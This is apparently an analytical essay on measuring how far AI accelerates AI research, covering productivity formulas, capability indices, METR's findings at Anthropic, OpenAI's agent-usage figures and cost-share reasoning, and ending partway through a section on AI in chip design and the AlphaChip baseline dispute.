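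Automating the last tasks also matters less if AI labour is scarce. In Tadepalli's model, if a company's chips can supply three times as much labour as its staff, total labour can't exceed four times the original amount. The company reaches that limit once AI can do 75% of the tasks, and automating the rest adds nothing until each chip supplies more labour. He uses an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, at which AI that could do only half of them would yield 3.2 times as much research as before.

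A threshold for the task share therefore can't be used as a threshold for speed. To double the speed of research with a fixed stock of chips, people would have to work 3.5 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, or 5.4 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.7 with equal weights. If AI's part took no time, AI would have to do the work that originally took 72% of the hours in the first case and 81% in the second. At an elasticity of 0.5, even doing 100% of it would only double the speed.

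Developers' computing power is also growing. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which by Greenblatt's formula increases research 1.6-fold a year even if AI contributes nothing. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while AI made researchers 3.5 times as fast, the company would do 5.1 times as much research as before. AI's help would account for a factor of 2, and the additional chips for a factor of about 2.5.

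## Finding how much of an acceleration AI caused

That last calculation works out the total acceleration from what AI and chips each contribute. At a real company, people can measure the total but have to infer how much each contributed.

Three rates matter. Let r_now be the company's current rate of progress, r_base its rate in an earlier baseline period, and r_without the rate it would have now if nobody there used AI in the work. Then:

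acceleration = r_now ÷ r_base

AI's share of the acceleration = (r_now − r_without) ÷ (r_now − r_base)

The numerator of the second fraction is the AI-attributable part of the acceleration, the part that would vanish without AI. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and now gain 19, an acceleration of 1.9 times. If the models would gain 11.8 points without AI, then AI accounts for 7.2 of the 9 extra points, or 80%. The share can exceed 100%. If good ideas had become so scarce that the rate without AI would have dropped to 8, AI's share would be 11/9, or 122%.

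Nobody can observe r_without, so most of the disagreement is about its value. But the other two numbers are also harder to measure than they look.

### Reading a speed off an index

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models soon answer nearly everything correctly. A capability index joins many benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, which reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The expected score is:

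score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D. If the slope, α, is 0.1, a model 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and one 40 points above it scores 98%. The second 20 points of capability add only 10 percentage points to the score on this benchmark, but they would add more on a harder one. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Scores from models tested on both benchmarks place the two on the same scale.

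The rate of progress is the slope of a line fitted to models' capability scores over time. In Epoch AI's table, the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130.0 in June 2024 and the October version scores 134.3, which is a rate of 12.6 points a year. But the confidence interval for the October score runs from 129.9 to 138.7, so even if the June score were exact, the rate could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 26 points a year. A useful estimate of the slope requires many models and at least a year of data.

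The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* admits that this is false but defends the assumption as the simplest place to start, and notes that the results seem consistent with experts' assessments. But the choice of benchmarks still matters. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the high end, so the same models could show an acceleration on one index and not on the other.

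Index points also have no natural size. Calling progress "twice as fast" assumes that going from 150 to 160 is as big a step as going from 130 to 140, and nothing outside the model guarantees this.

### Efficiency as a second measure

Computing power does have a natural unit, so another approach is to measure how much less of it developers need each year to get the same result. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every 8 months.

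A halving time of 8 months means 1.5 halvings a year, or a 2.8-fold yearly gain. If the halving time fell to 4 months, there would be 3 halvings a year, or an 8-fold yearly gain. The acceleration would be 2, because halvings would happen twice as often. Dividing 8 by 2.8 would overstate the acceleration.

Measuring efficiency can also, in principle, separate better methods from bigger training runs, but the estimates are too rough to detect a doubling in the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, which means a yearly gain of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists their estimate with two others, which have halving times of 6 and 7½ months. The three central values agree well, but a drop from 8 months to 4 would still fit easily inside Ho and colleagues' interval.

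The choice of models can matter even more than the statistics. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives a much higher estimate than earlier work, but a reader objected that the result depends mostly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely believed to have used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model of similar ability looks far more efficient. Leaving them out would probably bring the estimate closer to the earlier ones.

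The effects of better methods and bigger training runs may not be fully separable. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that some innovations help more at larger scales. If so, part of what looks like an efficiency gain comes from using more chips.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR had better data than any of these public studies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

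The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic gave METR access to benchmark scores for internal models, records of training compute, headcount, past efficiency gains and internal documents on autonomous research by AI. Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive in a few cases.

METR's central conclusion is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up (interval 1.5 to 2.8) that METR measured in benchmark scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

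The interval covers only one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. An unusually low baseline would have to be 36% higher to account for the whole gap.

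Unreleased models also affect the result. The Indian Express describes three, whose training ended between July and October 2026. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 that Anthropic had reported in the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, which someone could still argue for from the public models alone.

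Adding unreleased models can create a false acceleration if the models are not all dated the same way. Suppose capability rises by one point a month and the company releases each model three months after training ends. An analyst dates one model by its release last October and another by the end of its training this October. The first model finished training in July of last year, so the analyst sees a gain of 15 points in 12 months and calculates an acceleration of 1.25, even though the rate of progress did not change.

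### The baseline, and an earlier doubling

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so almost all of it comes after that change.

If Anthropic's models followed the same pattern, a baseline rate of 10 points a year after April 2024 would imply a rate of about 5.3 before then. Starting the baseline in March 2022 would lower its average to 7.2, so the same current rate of 19 would be a 2.6-fold acceleration instead of a 1.9-fold one.

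The acceleration of 2024 also shows that the size of an acceleration reveals little about its cause. Epoch AI links it to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. AI is very unlikely to have done much of the research behind this change, since in METR's trial the tools of early 2025 still slowed experienced developers down. The pace of progress therefore nearly doubled once with little help from AI, and a second near-doubling wouldn't be evidence of AI's help unless other explanations failed.

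An analyst who picks the date of a break after seeing the data can also mistake noise for an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line, to each measure and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, again because of reasoning models.

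### Ruling out computing power

CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. If training compute triples every year both before and after October 2025, it adds about the same number of points each year, so it can't explain why progress sped up, even if it contributed a lot to progress overall.

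But this makes the rest of the change larger. Suppose growth in training compute supplied 5 of the 10 points a year in the baseline period and still supplies 5 of the 19 points today. Everything else then rose from 5 points a year to 14, a 2.8-fold increase. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report, METR had expected any marked acceleration to be surprising because, with diminishing returns and so much dependence on computing power, some other input would probably have had to grow remarkably fast.

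METR's statement covers only training compute, so it doesn't establish that AI labour caused the acceleration, though AI labour is an obvious candidate. A company could also have added more staff than usual, bought more computing power for experiments or found an unusually good training method. Any acceleration from these causes would count towards the non-AI part.

### A guess of 80%

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stresses that this is uncertain. It thinks AI's share has grown over time and that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. In its public findings, METR describes interviews and surveys as consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. The surveys include the staff polls that METR considered very weak evidence.

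Greenblatt's formula gives a rough check on METR's guess. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra points, it raised the rate from 10 points a year to 17.2. AI would need to make staff 2.7 times as productive to do that, if all progress comes from research and computing power for experiments follows its old trend. That is close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5 from merged code. If half of the baseline progress came from growth in training compute, AI would have raised the other half from 5 points a year to 12.2, and staff would need to be about 5 times as productive. Few people outside Anthropic's own polls would estimate a gain that large. METR's guess is therefore plausible, but it is harder to defend if more of the earlier progress came from bigger training runs.

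Outsiders can't take the check much further. Mowshowitz writes that METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, from which the company could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

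### The bias towards tasks with clear answers

METR warns that the index could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Developers can train models intensively on such tasks, since a program can reward each correct answer. Agents can also tell whether an experiment has raised scores on these tasks, so AI-assisted research may improve these abilities first.

Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year on checkable tasks and 6 on open-ended ones, and now gain 19 and 6. Progress has accelerated by a factor of 1.9 on checkable tasks and is unchanged on open-ended ones. The yearly gain on an index that weights the two equally would rise from 8 points to 12.5, an acceleration of 1.56.

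Naam found that agents at OpenAI do much worse on real work than on tests, which supports this sort of doubt. But his evidence comes from a different company, and it measures how well agents work rather than how fast new models improve. A developer could make quick progress with agents that fail half the time if its researchers caught the failures with little effort.

The index could also understate progress. METR saw signs that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects, and that some growth rates have risen again recently.

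### AI's part of 1.9

Accepting both the 1.9 and the 80% still leaves a choice of how to combine them. The simplest rule is additive. The acceleration adds 0.9 to the old rate of 1, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would raise the rate to 1.72. This rule suits causes that work separately, such as an AI-assisted team improving a model's coding while another team finds better data for mathematics.

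Causes can also multiply each other's effects. For example, a new training method might make every experiment more useful, including the extra ones that AI made possible. Shares of a product are easiest to take in logarithms, which gives 1.9^0.8 = 1.67 for AI alone and 1.9^0.2 = 1.14 for the other causes. These multiply to 1.9. The additive rule gives 1.72 and 1.18, which multiply to 2.03, more than the total acceleration.

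| Overall acceleration | AI alone, additive | AI alone, logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 (hypothetical) | 8.2 | 6.3 |

At today's speeds, the choice of rule matters much less than the uncertainty about the acceleration itself. It would matter a great deal at a tenfold acceleration, so a company that plans to report AI's part of an acceleration should choose a rule before reaching that level.

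The two inputs also refer to different periods. The 1.9 is an average since October 2025, but the 80% is for October 2026. Suppose the acceleration was 1.6 in the first six months, with 40% of it due to AI, and 2.2 in the next six, with 80% due to AI. The average is still 1.9, but under the additive rule, AI alone gives 1.24 in the first six months and 1.96 in the next six. The 1.72 is then too high for the first period and too low for the second, when AI's effect is close to a doubling.

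### Anthropic's own estimates

This distinction helps explain why Anthropic and METR seemed to disagree. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also said the overall factor could plausibly exceed 2.

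METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

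Mowshowitz reports that in September Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Its figure for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. None of these numbers clearly contradicts METR's. If progress became 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, a company could truthfully say that AI had not yet doubled its speed, and an outside evaluator could truthfully say that progress was about twice as fast. METR's criticism is still fair, because an estimate of 1.97 with wide error bars gives almost no reason to think the true value is below 2 rather than above it.

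### When neither can do the work alone

The arithmetic so far divides only the increase in speed. Dividing the whole output is harder, because people and AI produce most of it together. Suppose a research group produces 10 improvements a year without AI and 19 with it. AI alone would produce none, because it can't choose what to work on.

Without AI, the group would lose 9 of its 19 improvements (47%). Without people, it would lose all 19 (100%). The two losses add up to 147% because the 9 improvements that need both AI and people are counted twice. The percentages therefore can't be shares of a whole, though each correctly gives the loss from removing either AI or people.

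The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint product into shares that add up to the total. Suppose the contributors join one at a time. Each one's share is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order. AI adds 0 if it joins first and 9 if it joins second, so its share is 4.5, or 24% of the total. People add 10 if they join first and 19 if they join second, so their share is 14.5, or 76%.

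The next table shows what happens if AI learns to produce more on its own while the total stays at 19.

| Improvements AI makes alone | Lost by removing AI | Lost by removing people | AI's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 100% | 24% |
| 5 | 47% | 74% | 37% |
| 10 | 47% | 47% | 50% |

The loss from removing AI measures how much the group depends on it. A government could use this loss to estimate how much a ban on AI research agents would slow a developer. It also fits the definition of AI-attributable acceleration. In this example, AI accounts for the entire rise from 10 to 19, even though its Shapley share of the output is only 24%.

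But the loss from removing AI is 47% in every row, so it can't show whether AI is becoming able to continue the work without people. The loss from removing people can show this, so it is the more useful measure for anyone worried about AI improving itself without human control. At Anthropic, that loss is probably still near 100%, since METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

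The Shapley share is useful for dividing credit or money when the parts must add up to 100%, but it depends on who counts as a contributor. Suppose the group lists its chips as a third contributor, and nothing gets done without them. AI now adds 9 only when it joins last, which happens in two of the six possible orders. Its average falls to 3, or 16% of the total, while people and chips get 42% each. The work hasn't changed, and removing AI would still reduce the total by 47%.

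The estimated loss from removing AI depends on what "without AI" means. If the group lost its AI tomorrow, people who were out of practice might manage only 8 improvements a year, a loss of 58%. If it had never used AI, it might have spent the money on more staff and reached 12, a loss of 37%. METR's idea of taking AI away from randomly chosen people for a month would measure something close to the loss from sudden removal. The loss compared with never having used AI depends on what the company would have bought instead.

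## Spending, headcount and computing power as evidence

Records of spending, staff and computing power show what a company bought. Using them doesn't require guessing what it would have bought instead of AI, or relying on anyone's opinion of how useful AI is. The records can still mislead, because spending on an input can fall while that input does more of the work.

### Why economists weight inputs by cost

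If a lab spends $70 of every $100 on computing power and $30 on staff, computing power has a cost share of 70%. Economists use cost shares as weights when inputs grow at different rates:

growth in output ≈ sum over inputs of (cost share × growth of that input)

If an extra dollar of computing power added more research than an extra dollar of wages, a lab would move money from wages to computing power until the two added the same amount. Each input's contribution to growth would then be proportional to its share of spending. If a lab spends 70% of its budget on computing power and 30% on staff, and 1% more of both produces 1% more research, computing power adds 0.7% and staff add 0.3%. Robert Solow used similar weights in 1957 to separate the part of US economic growth that came from more machinery from that which came from better technology.

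Cost shares work as weights only for small changes. A cost share of 5% implies that using 1% less AI would reduce output by about 0.05%, but it doesn't show what would happen if the AI disappeared. They also work only if the company buys as much of each input as it finds worthwhile. If chips are scarce and managers ration them, an extra hour of computing power is worth more than its price, so the cost share gives computing power too little weight. If staff run agents without seeing the bill, they may continue until the last dollar spent adds almost nothing, and the cost share then gives the agents too much weight.

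### Four measures of a company's inputs

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures of AI R&D automation. Four of them track where a company's money, people, computing power and hours go.

| Measure | Possible sign of automation | Other possible causes | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share of R&D spending | It rises | Bigger training runs, dearer chips, waste | Company accountants; governments, in confidence |
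| Number of researchers | It falls, or the gap between the most and least productive widens | Funding, the job market, a new strategy | Personnel departments; outsiders, roughly, from LinkedIn |
| Distribution of computing power | More goes to internal agents | More efficient software, customer demand | Companies; governments, in confidence; outsiders, roughly, from spending |
| Researchers' use of time | It moves from coding and experiments to directing and checking AI | New company priorities | Companies, with time-tracking software |

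The capital share is the cost of computing power for R&D divided by all R&D spending, including wages. It was probably high before agents could do much. According to Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, of which $5 billion went to R&D. If OpenAI's other R&D costs had been $1 billion (a made-up figure), its capital share would have been 83%. Spending another $500 million to run agents would have raised it only to 85%, while doubling the computing power for training and experiments would have raised it to 91%. A steep rise is therefore more likely to come from bigger training runs than from agents.

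The capital share also counts some human work as capital, since part of the price of a chip pays the people who designed and made it. Chan and colleagues mention a broader measure of how far AI R&D could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. This measure would be much harder to calculate, but it comes closer to what people worried about self-improving AI want to know.

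A growing research staff wouldn't show that automation had stalled. Until AI can do everything, it may make each researcher more valuable, so a company might hire more of them. A widening gap in performance between researchers could be a better early sign of automation, because it might mean that some get far more out of AI than others. But companies would have to estimate performance from salaries, computing budgets or completed goals, all of which are poor measures of research.

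Comparing the computing power used by internal agents with that used by the models that serve customers helps to separate automation from the company's general growth. But this distribution can also change for reasons unrelated to automation. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model on 7 August 2026, the number of processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. OpenAI reports that the allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

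The computing power a project uses is also a poor guide to how much human work goes into it. According to Raj, safety work at Anthropic used about 6% of the computing power for AI R&D in one week of July, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. The company warned that safety research can take a lot of human work without needing much computing power.

Records of how researchers spend their time would capture this work, although screen-monitoring software would miss thinking done away from a computer. Hours also shift when priorities change. OpenAI reports that documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, partly in response to the Hugging Face incident in July. A fall in how often people ask colleagues for help is more convincing evidence. Several OpenAI teams had fewer researchers ask for help with troubleshooting, and one stopped holding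 its help sessions. The company also found fewer requests in one of its main support channels and didn't think they had moved to another channel run by people.

Companies would collect most of these numbers themselves, and one that feared regulation could understate its automation. Spending data has an advantage because companies already track R&D costs for tax purposes. Data on how a company distributes its computing power is more sensitive because it would show rivals how large the company's resources are and how productively it uses them. Governments could collect this data confidentially and publish industry totals.

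### OpenAI's agent bill

OpenAI has published how much its researchers use agents, valued at the prices it charges customers. TechRadar adds the figures for September.

| Daily agent use per researcher, 2026 | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

The bill for the median researcher quadrupled in about two months. Fortune (2026) interprets the gap between the heaviest users and the median researcher as a difference in skill, with a few people comfortable running many agents and most using them sparingly. OpenAI says the heaviest users are pulling further ahead. Their usage rose from 7 times the median researcher's in September to 10 times in October, but it was about 12 times in August.

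Calculating agents' share of costs requires the average daily spending on agents per researcher, which is higher than the median here. A tenth of researchers use at least $23,000 a day and another 40% use at least $2,400, so the average is at least $3,260. If a researcher costs the company $4,000 a day, agents account for at least about 45% of OpenAI's combined spending on researchers and agents, excluding the computing power for experiments.

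But OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and The Rundown AI points out that the figures don't show what running the agents costs the company. If the real cost were a quarter of the list price, the lower limit would fall from 45% to 17%. List prices show what an outside company would pay for the same use, which makes them more useful for comparing companies than for describing OpenAI's budget.

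The steep rise is also hard to interpret. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the median bill stayed near $150 a day from June into July, then climbed to about $600 by late August. More agents, longer tasks or a switch to a more expensive model could each have caused it.

Measures of quantity avoid the problem of price but have other faults. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher's AI tools generated more than 50 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models produce) in June 2026 as in November 2025. The count includes text that turned out to be useless.

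OpenAI also counts agent-workdays, which are eight hours of agent running time each. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this is 24.8 hours of running time, often from several agents at once, and doesn't mean 3.1 times as much research. By October the figure was 5.7 per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the May figure. A slow agent adds more to this count than a fast one doing the same job.

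### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

Nobody knows how much the last dollar spent on agents adds, so OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep access to them at all. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, the median of 101 respondents would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the most advanced coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

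These answers imply that agents raise productivity. If a team of 6 with agents would do as well as a team of 10 without them, agents make each person 1.67 times (10/6) as productive. The answer about computing power implies a smaller gain. By Greenblatt's formula, a team that loses 30% of its computing power does 15% less research, and each person would have to be 1.34 times as productive to make up for the loss.

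Both figures are far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff estimated in March. If agents made people 4 times as productive, a team should be willing to give up 75% of its headcount to keep the agents. The companies and their models differ, which may explain some of the gap, but the questions probably matter too, because it is easier to name a large multiple than to say that three-quarters of one's colleagues could go.

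The trade-off answers are hypothetical and have biases in both directions. People may refuse to trade away colleagues out of loyalty, which would make agents look less valuable. So would imagining that they could keep older agents, because respondents would then have valued only the improvement since those versions. In the other direction, three months is too short to hire replacements, so losing agents for that long would hurt more than never having had them.

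The answers also suggest that many researchers would use fewer agents if their teams had to pay list prices. If each researcher costs $4,000 a day, 40% of a team's headcount costs $1,600 a day per team member, which is less than the median researcher's $2,400 of daily agent use at list prices. However, the 40% and $2,400 figures are medians that may come from different people, and a colleague may be worth more than their pay.

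In another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The result would be the same whether the new model was worth slightly more than the alternative or ten times as much.

### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

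Raj reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had around 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any given time on its most-used internal platform. If that many ran around the clock, they supplied 90,000 agent-workdays per calendar day. For a research staff of 3,000 (again a made-up number), that would be 30 agent-workdays per person, over five times OpenAI's October figure.

That difference may come mostly from what counts as an agent. One researcher's request can start a main agent that hands parts of the job to ten others, and a company could multiply its count by splitting jobs more finely. An agent that designs an experiment also counts the same as one that waits for the experiment to finish.

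However, the agents were probably not idle. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If all of them came from these 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision at least every 80 seconds or so on average. But busy agents can still do unnecessary work, and the count doesn't measure what the agents cost or how valuable their results were.

### When the price of AI work falls

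A more basic problem is that AI's share of spending can fall while AI does more work, even if the accounts are perfect. Suppose a team spends $4,000 a day on people and $1,000 on AI, so AI accounts for 20% of spending. If the price of AI work then falls tenfold and the team uses five times as much of it, the AI bill drops to $500. With spending on people unchanged, AI's share drops to 11%.

Whether the share rises or falls depends on how easily AI can replace people. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution between their work and AI's, and let p be the new price of AI as a fraction of the old one. If the number of people and their pay stay the same, and the team always chooses the cheapest mix for what it produces, then:

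amount of AI work is multiplied by p^(−σ)

spending on AI is multiplied by p^(1−σ)

The table shows the effect of a tenfold price cut (p = 0.1) on the same team.

| Elasticity (σ) | Amount of AI work | AI's cost share, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 7% |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 11% |
| 1 | 10 times | 20% |
| 2 | 100 times | 71% |

AI does more work in every row, but its share of costs rises only in the last row. A falling share is therefore not evidence that AI is doing less. The share could fall because AI has become cheap while people still do the parts it can't replace.

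One remedy is to value both periods at the same prices. At the old price, the team's AI work would now cost $5,000 a day, a share of 56%. That is too high, because the team would never have bought so much at the old price. The 11% share at the new price is too low, because it counts the most valuable uses of AI as if they were worth no more than the least valuable. A reasonable figure lies between the two. Weighting tasks by what people used to earn for them also uses old prices, and a forecaster who sets a threshold by the price of work must likewise choose which year's prices to use.

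The fourfold rise in OpenAI's median bill is ambiguous in the same way. Agents would be doing eight times as much work for researchers if the price of a completed task had halved, but only twice as much if researchers had switched to a model that costs twice as much per task. OpenAI could distinguish between these cases by publishing each month what it costs, at list prices, for its agents to complete the same set of tasks.

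Cost share understates AI's contribution when AI is cheap and hard to do without. In the hypothetical team with a $20 million budget, the agent accounted for 5% of costs, but a round of work would have taken twice as long without it. Cost share also understates AI's contribution when agent time is rationed, because researchers who can't get enough of it would gain more from another hour than the company pays for it.

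Cost share overstates AI's contribution when much of the spending goes to failed attempts or unneeded work. Agents at OpenAI fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, and the company's figures include failures at the same price as successes. Cost share also overstates the contribution when people could easily do the work instead. If a company's agents do a job for $900 that a contractor would do equally well for $1,000, its accounts show $900 of AI work, but losing the agents would cost it only $100.

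## Chip design: what AI does and how much it contributes

In chip design it is especially hard to say what a company would use instead of AI, because ordinary software took over much of the work decades ago. An AI that arranges parts on a chip may replace either an engineer or a program that would have done the job nearly as well.

### From specification to finished layout

Bringing a new leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). The design work has five main steps, and engineers often have to return to an earlier step when a later one reveals a problem.

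| Step | What engineers do | What conventional software already does |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Decide what the chip computes and how its parts fit together | Estimates the performance of a proposal |
| Logic code | Describe the circuits in a language such as Verilog | Catches errors in the code |
| Verification | Write tests and track down bugs | Simulates the circuit running the tests |
| Physical layout | Arrange the largest parts and tune the tools | Turns code into logic gates, places them and routes the wires |
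| Sign-off | Fix the remaining faults and approve the design | Checks timing, power and the factory's rules |

Verification takes the most time. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people working on chip projects, found that it takes roughly half of project time, close to the 53% in Siemens' *IC/ASIC Resource Trends* for 2018. Companies test so much because sending a design to the factory can cost tens of millions of dollars, and they can't patch a circuit afterwards as they would a program. In 2020, projects had about one verification engineer for every design engineer, and processor projects sometimes had five, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Beyond The Water Cooler* (2020). Verification engineers spend more time debugging than on anything else, according to the 2022 survey results reported by Harry Foster, Siemens' chief scientist for verification.

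The other four steps account for the remaining half, and published figures for each are scarce. If layout took 15% of the work, an AI that did it instantly would make the project at most 1.18 times as fast. Doubling the speed of verification would make the project 1.33 times as fast. Krishna and colleagues at the chip-design company Verkor cite Amdahl's law as their reason for building an agent that covers the whole process.

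### How many verification teams use AI

In the Siemens survey, 82.8% of respondents used AI in verification beyond the trial stage, but only 9.0% called it broadly integrated into their work. Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) lists the leading uses as debugging, writing tests and analyzing how much of a design the tests cover.

The 82.8% is a share of respondents, so a team that uses AI for one script counts as much as a team that uses it all day. The survey's definition of AI could also include optimization methods that companies used long before language models. Siemens sells verification software, so it has an interest in high adoption figures, though it also published the unflattering 9.0%.

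Vendors now sell AI agents for chip design. The references in *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) include Cadence's announcement of its ChipStack AI Super Agent and Siemens' announcement of agents for its Questa One verification tools. Independent measurements of how much work these products take over would be more useful than the announcements.

### AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip, introduced in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), has the longest public record of any AI system in chip design. It works on one part of the layout step, placing large components called macros, such as memory arrays. A block of a chip may contain a few hundred macros and millions of small logic gates. AlphaChip puts the macros on a grid one at a time, conventional software places groups of gates around them, and AlphaChip then gets a score for the whole arrangement. It trains on blocks from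 earlier chips before starting on a new one.

Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says that AlphaChip produces chip layouts in hours, while people take weeks or months. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, report that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, one of the company's AI chips, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. Wires were 3.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts for the v5e and 6.2% shorter for Trillium, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*.

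Goldie and colleagues say that AlphaChip laid out a larger proportion of the blocks in each new chip generation, but they don't give the total number of blocks. The 25 blocks it laid out in Trillium would be 50% of the total if the chip had 50 blocks and 10% if it had 250.

AlphaChip's share of the whole design effort is probably much smaller. Suppose each of the 25 layouts saved eight weeks of an engineer's time, or 200 weeks in all. A team of 300 engineers works about 31,000 engineer-weeks in two years, so AlphaChip would have saved 0.6% of the team's time. The project could still finish weeks earlier if many people were waiting for those layouts.

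Even the 200 weeks may be too high. Google DeepMind calculates the reduction in wire length by comparing AlphaChip's placements with those of the TPU design team. If the team placed the same blocks by hand for this comparison, AlphaChip improved the layouts without saving the team that work.

### The dispute over AlphaChip's baselines

In a 2021 article in *Nature*, AlphaChip's developers claimed that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as people's on all key measures. They also reported better results than two conventional methods, the academic program RePlAce and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and gradually stops accepting those that make it worse.

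Critics argued that the conventional methods would have done better with proper tuning. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed challenge. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* presents an expanded version of their tests.

Goldie and colleagues, who developed AlphaChip, replied that the first version of these tests had not run their method properly. They said it skipped the practice on earlier blocks, used 26 programs to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training too soon and relied on 45- and 12-nanometre designs, whereas Google's chips used processes below 7 nanometres. On one open-source processor, AlphaChip without the practice needed 48 hours to approach what it could do in 6 hours with it.

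Cheng and colleagues addressed much of this in expanded tests. They used the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, raised the number of collecting programs to 256, trained for twice the suggested number of rounds and added 7-nanometre designs. Annealing got the best score in 6 of 9 cases. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in 5 of 6 cases on measures of the finished layout. But AlphaChip's layouts had less total delay beyond the timing target than annealing's in 6 of 9 cases.

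In these tests, the score that AlphaChip and annealing try to minimize is:

score = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

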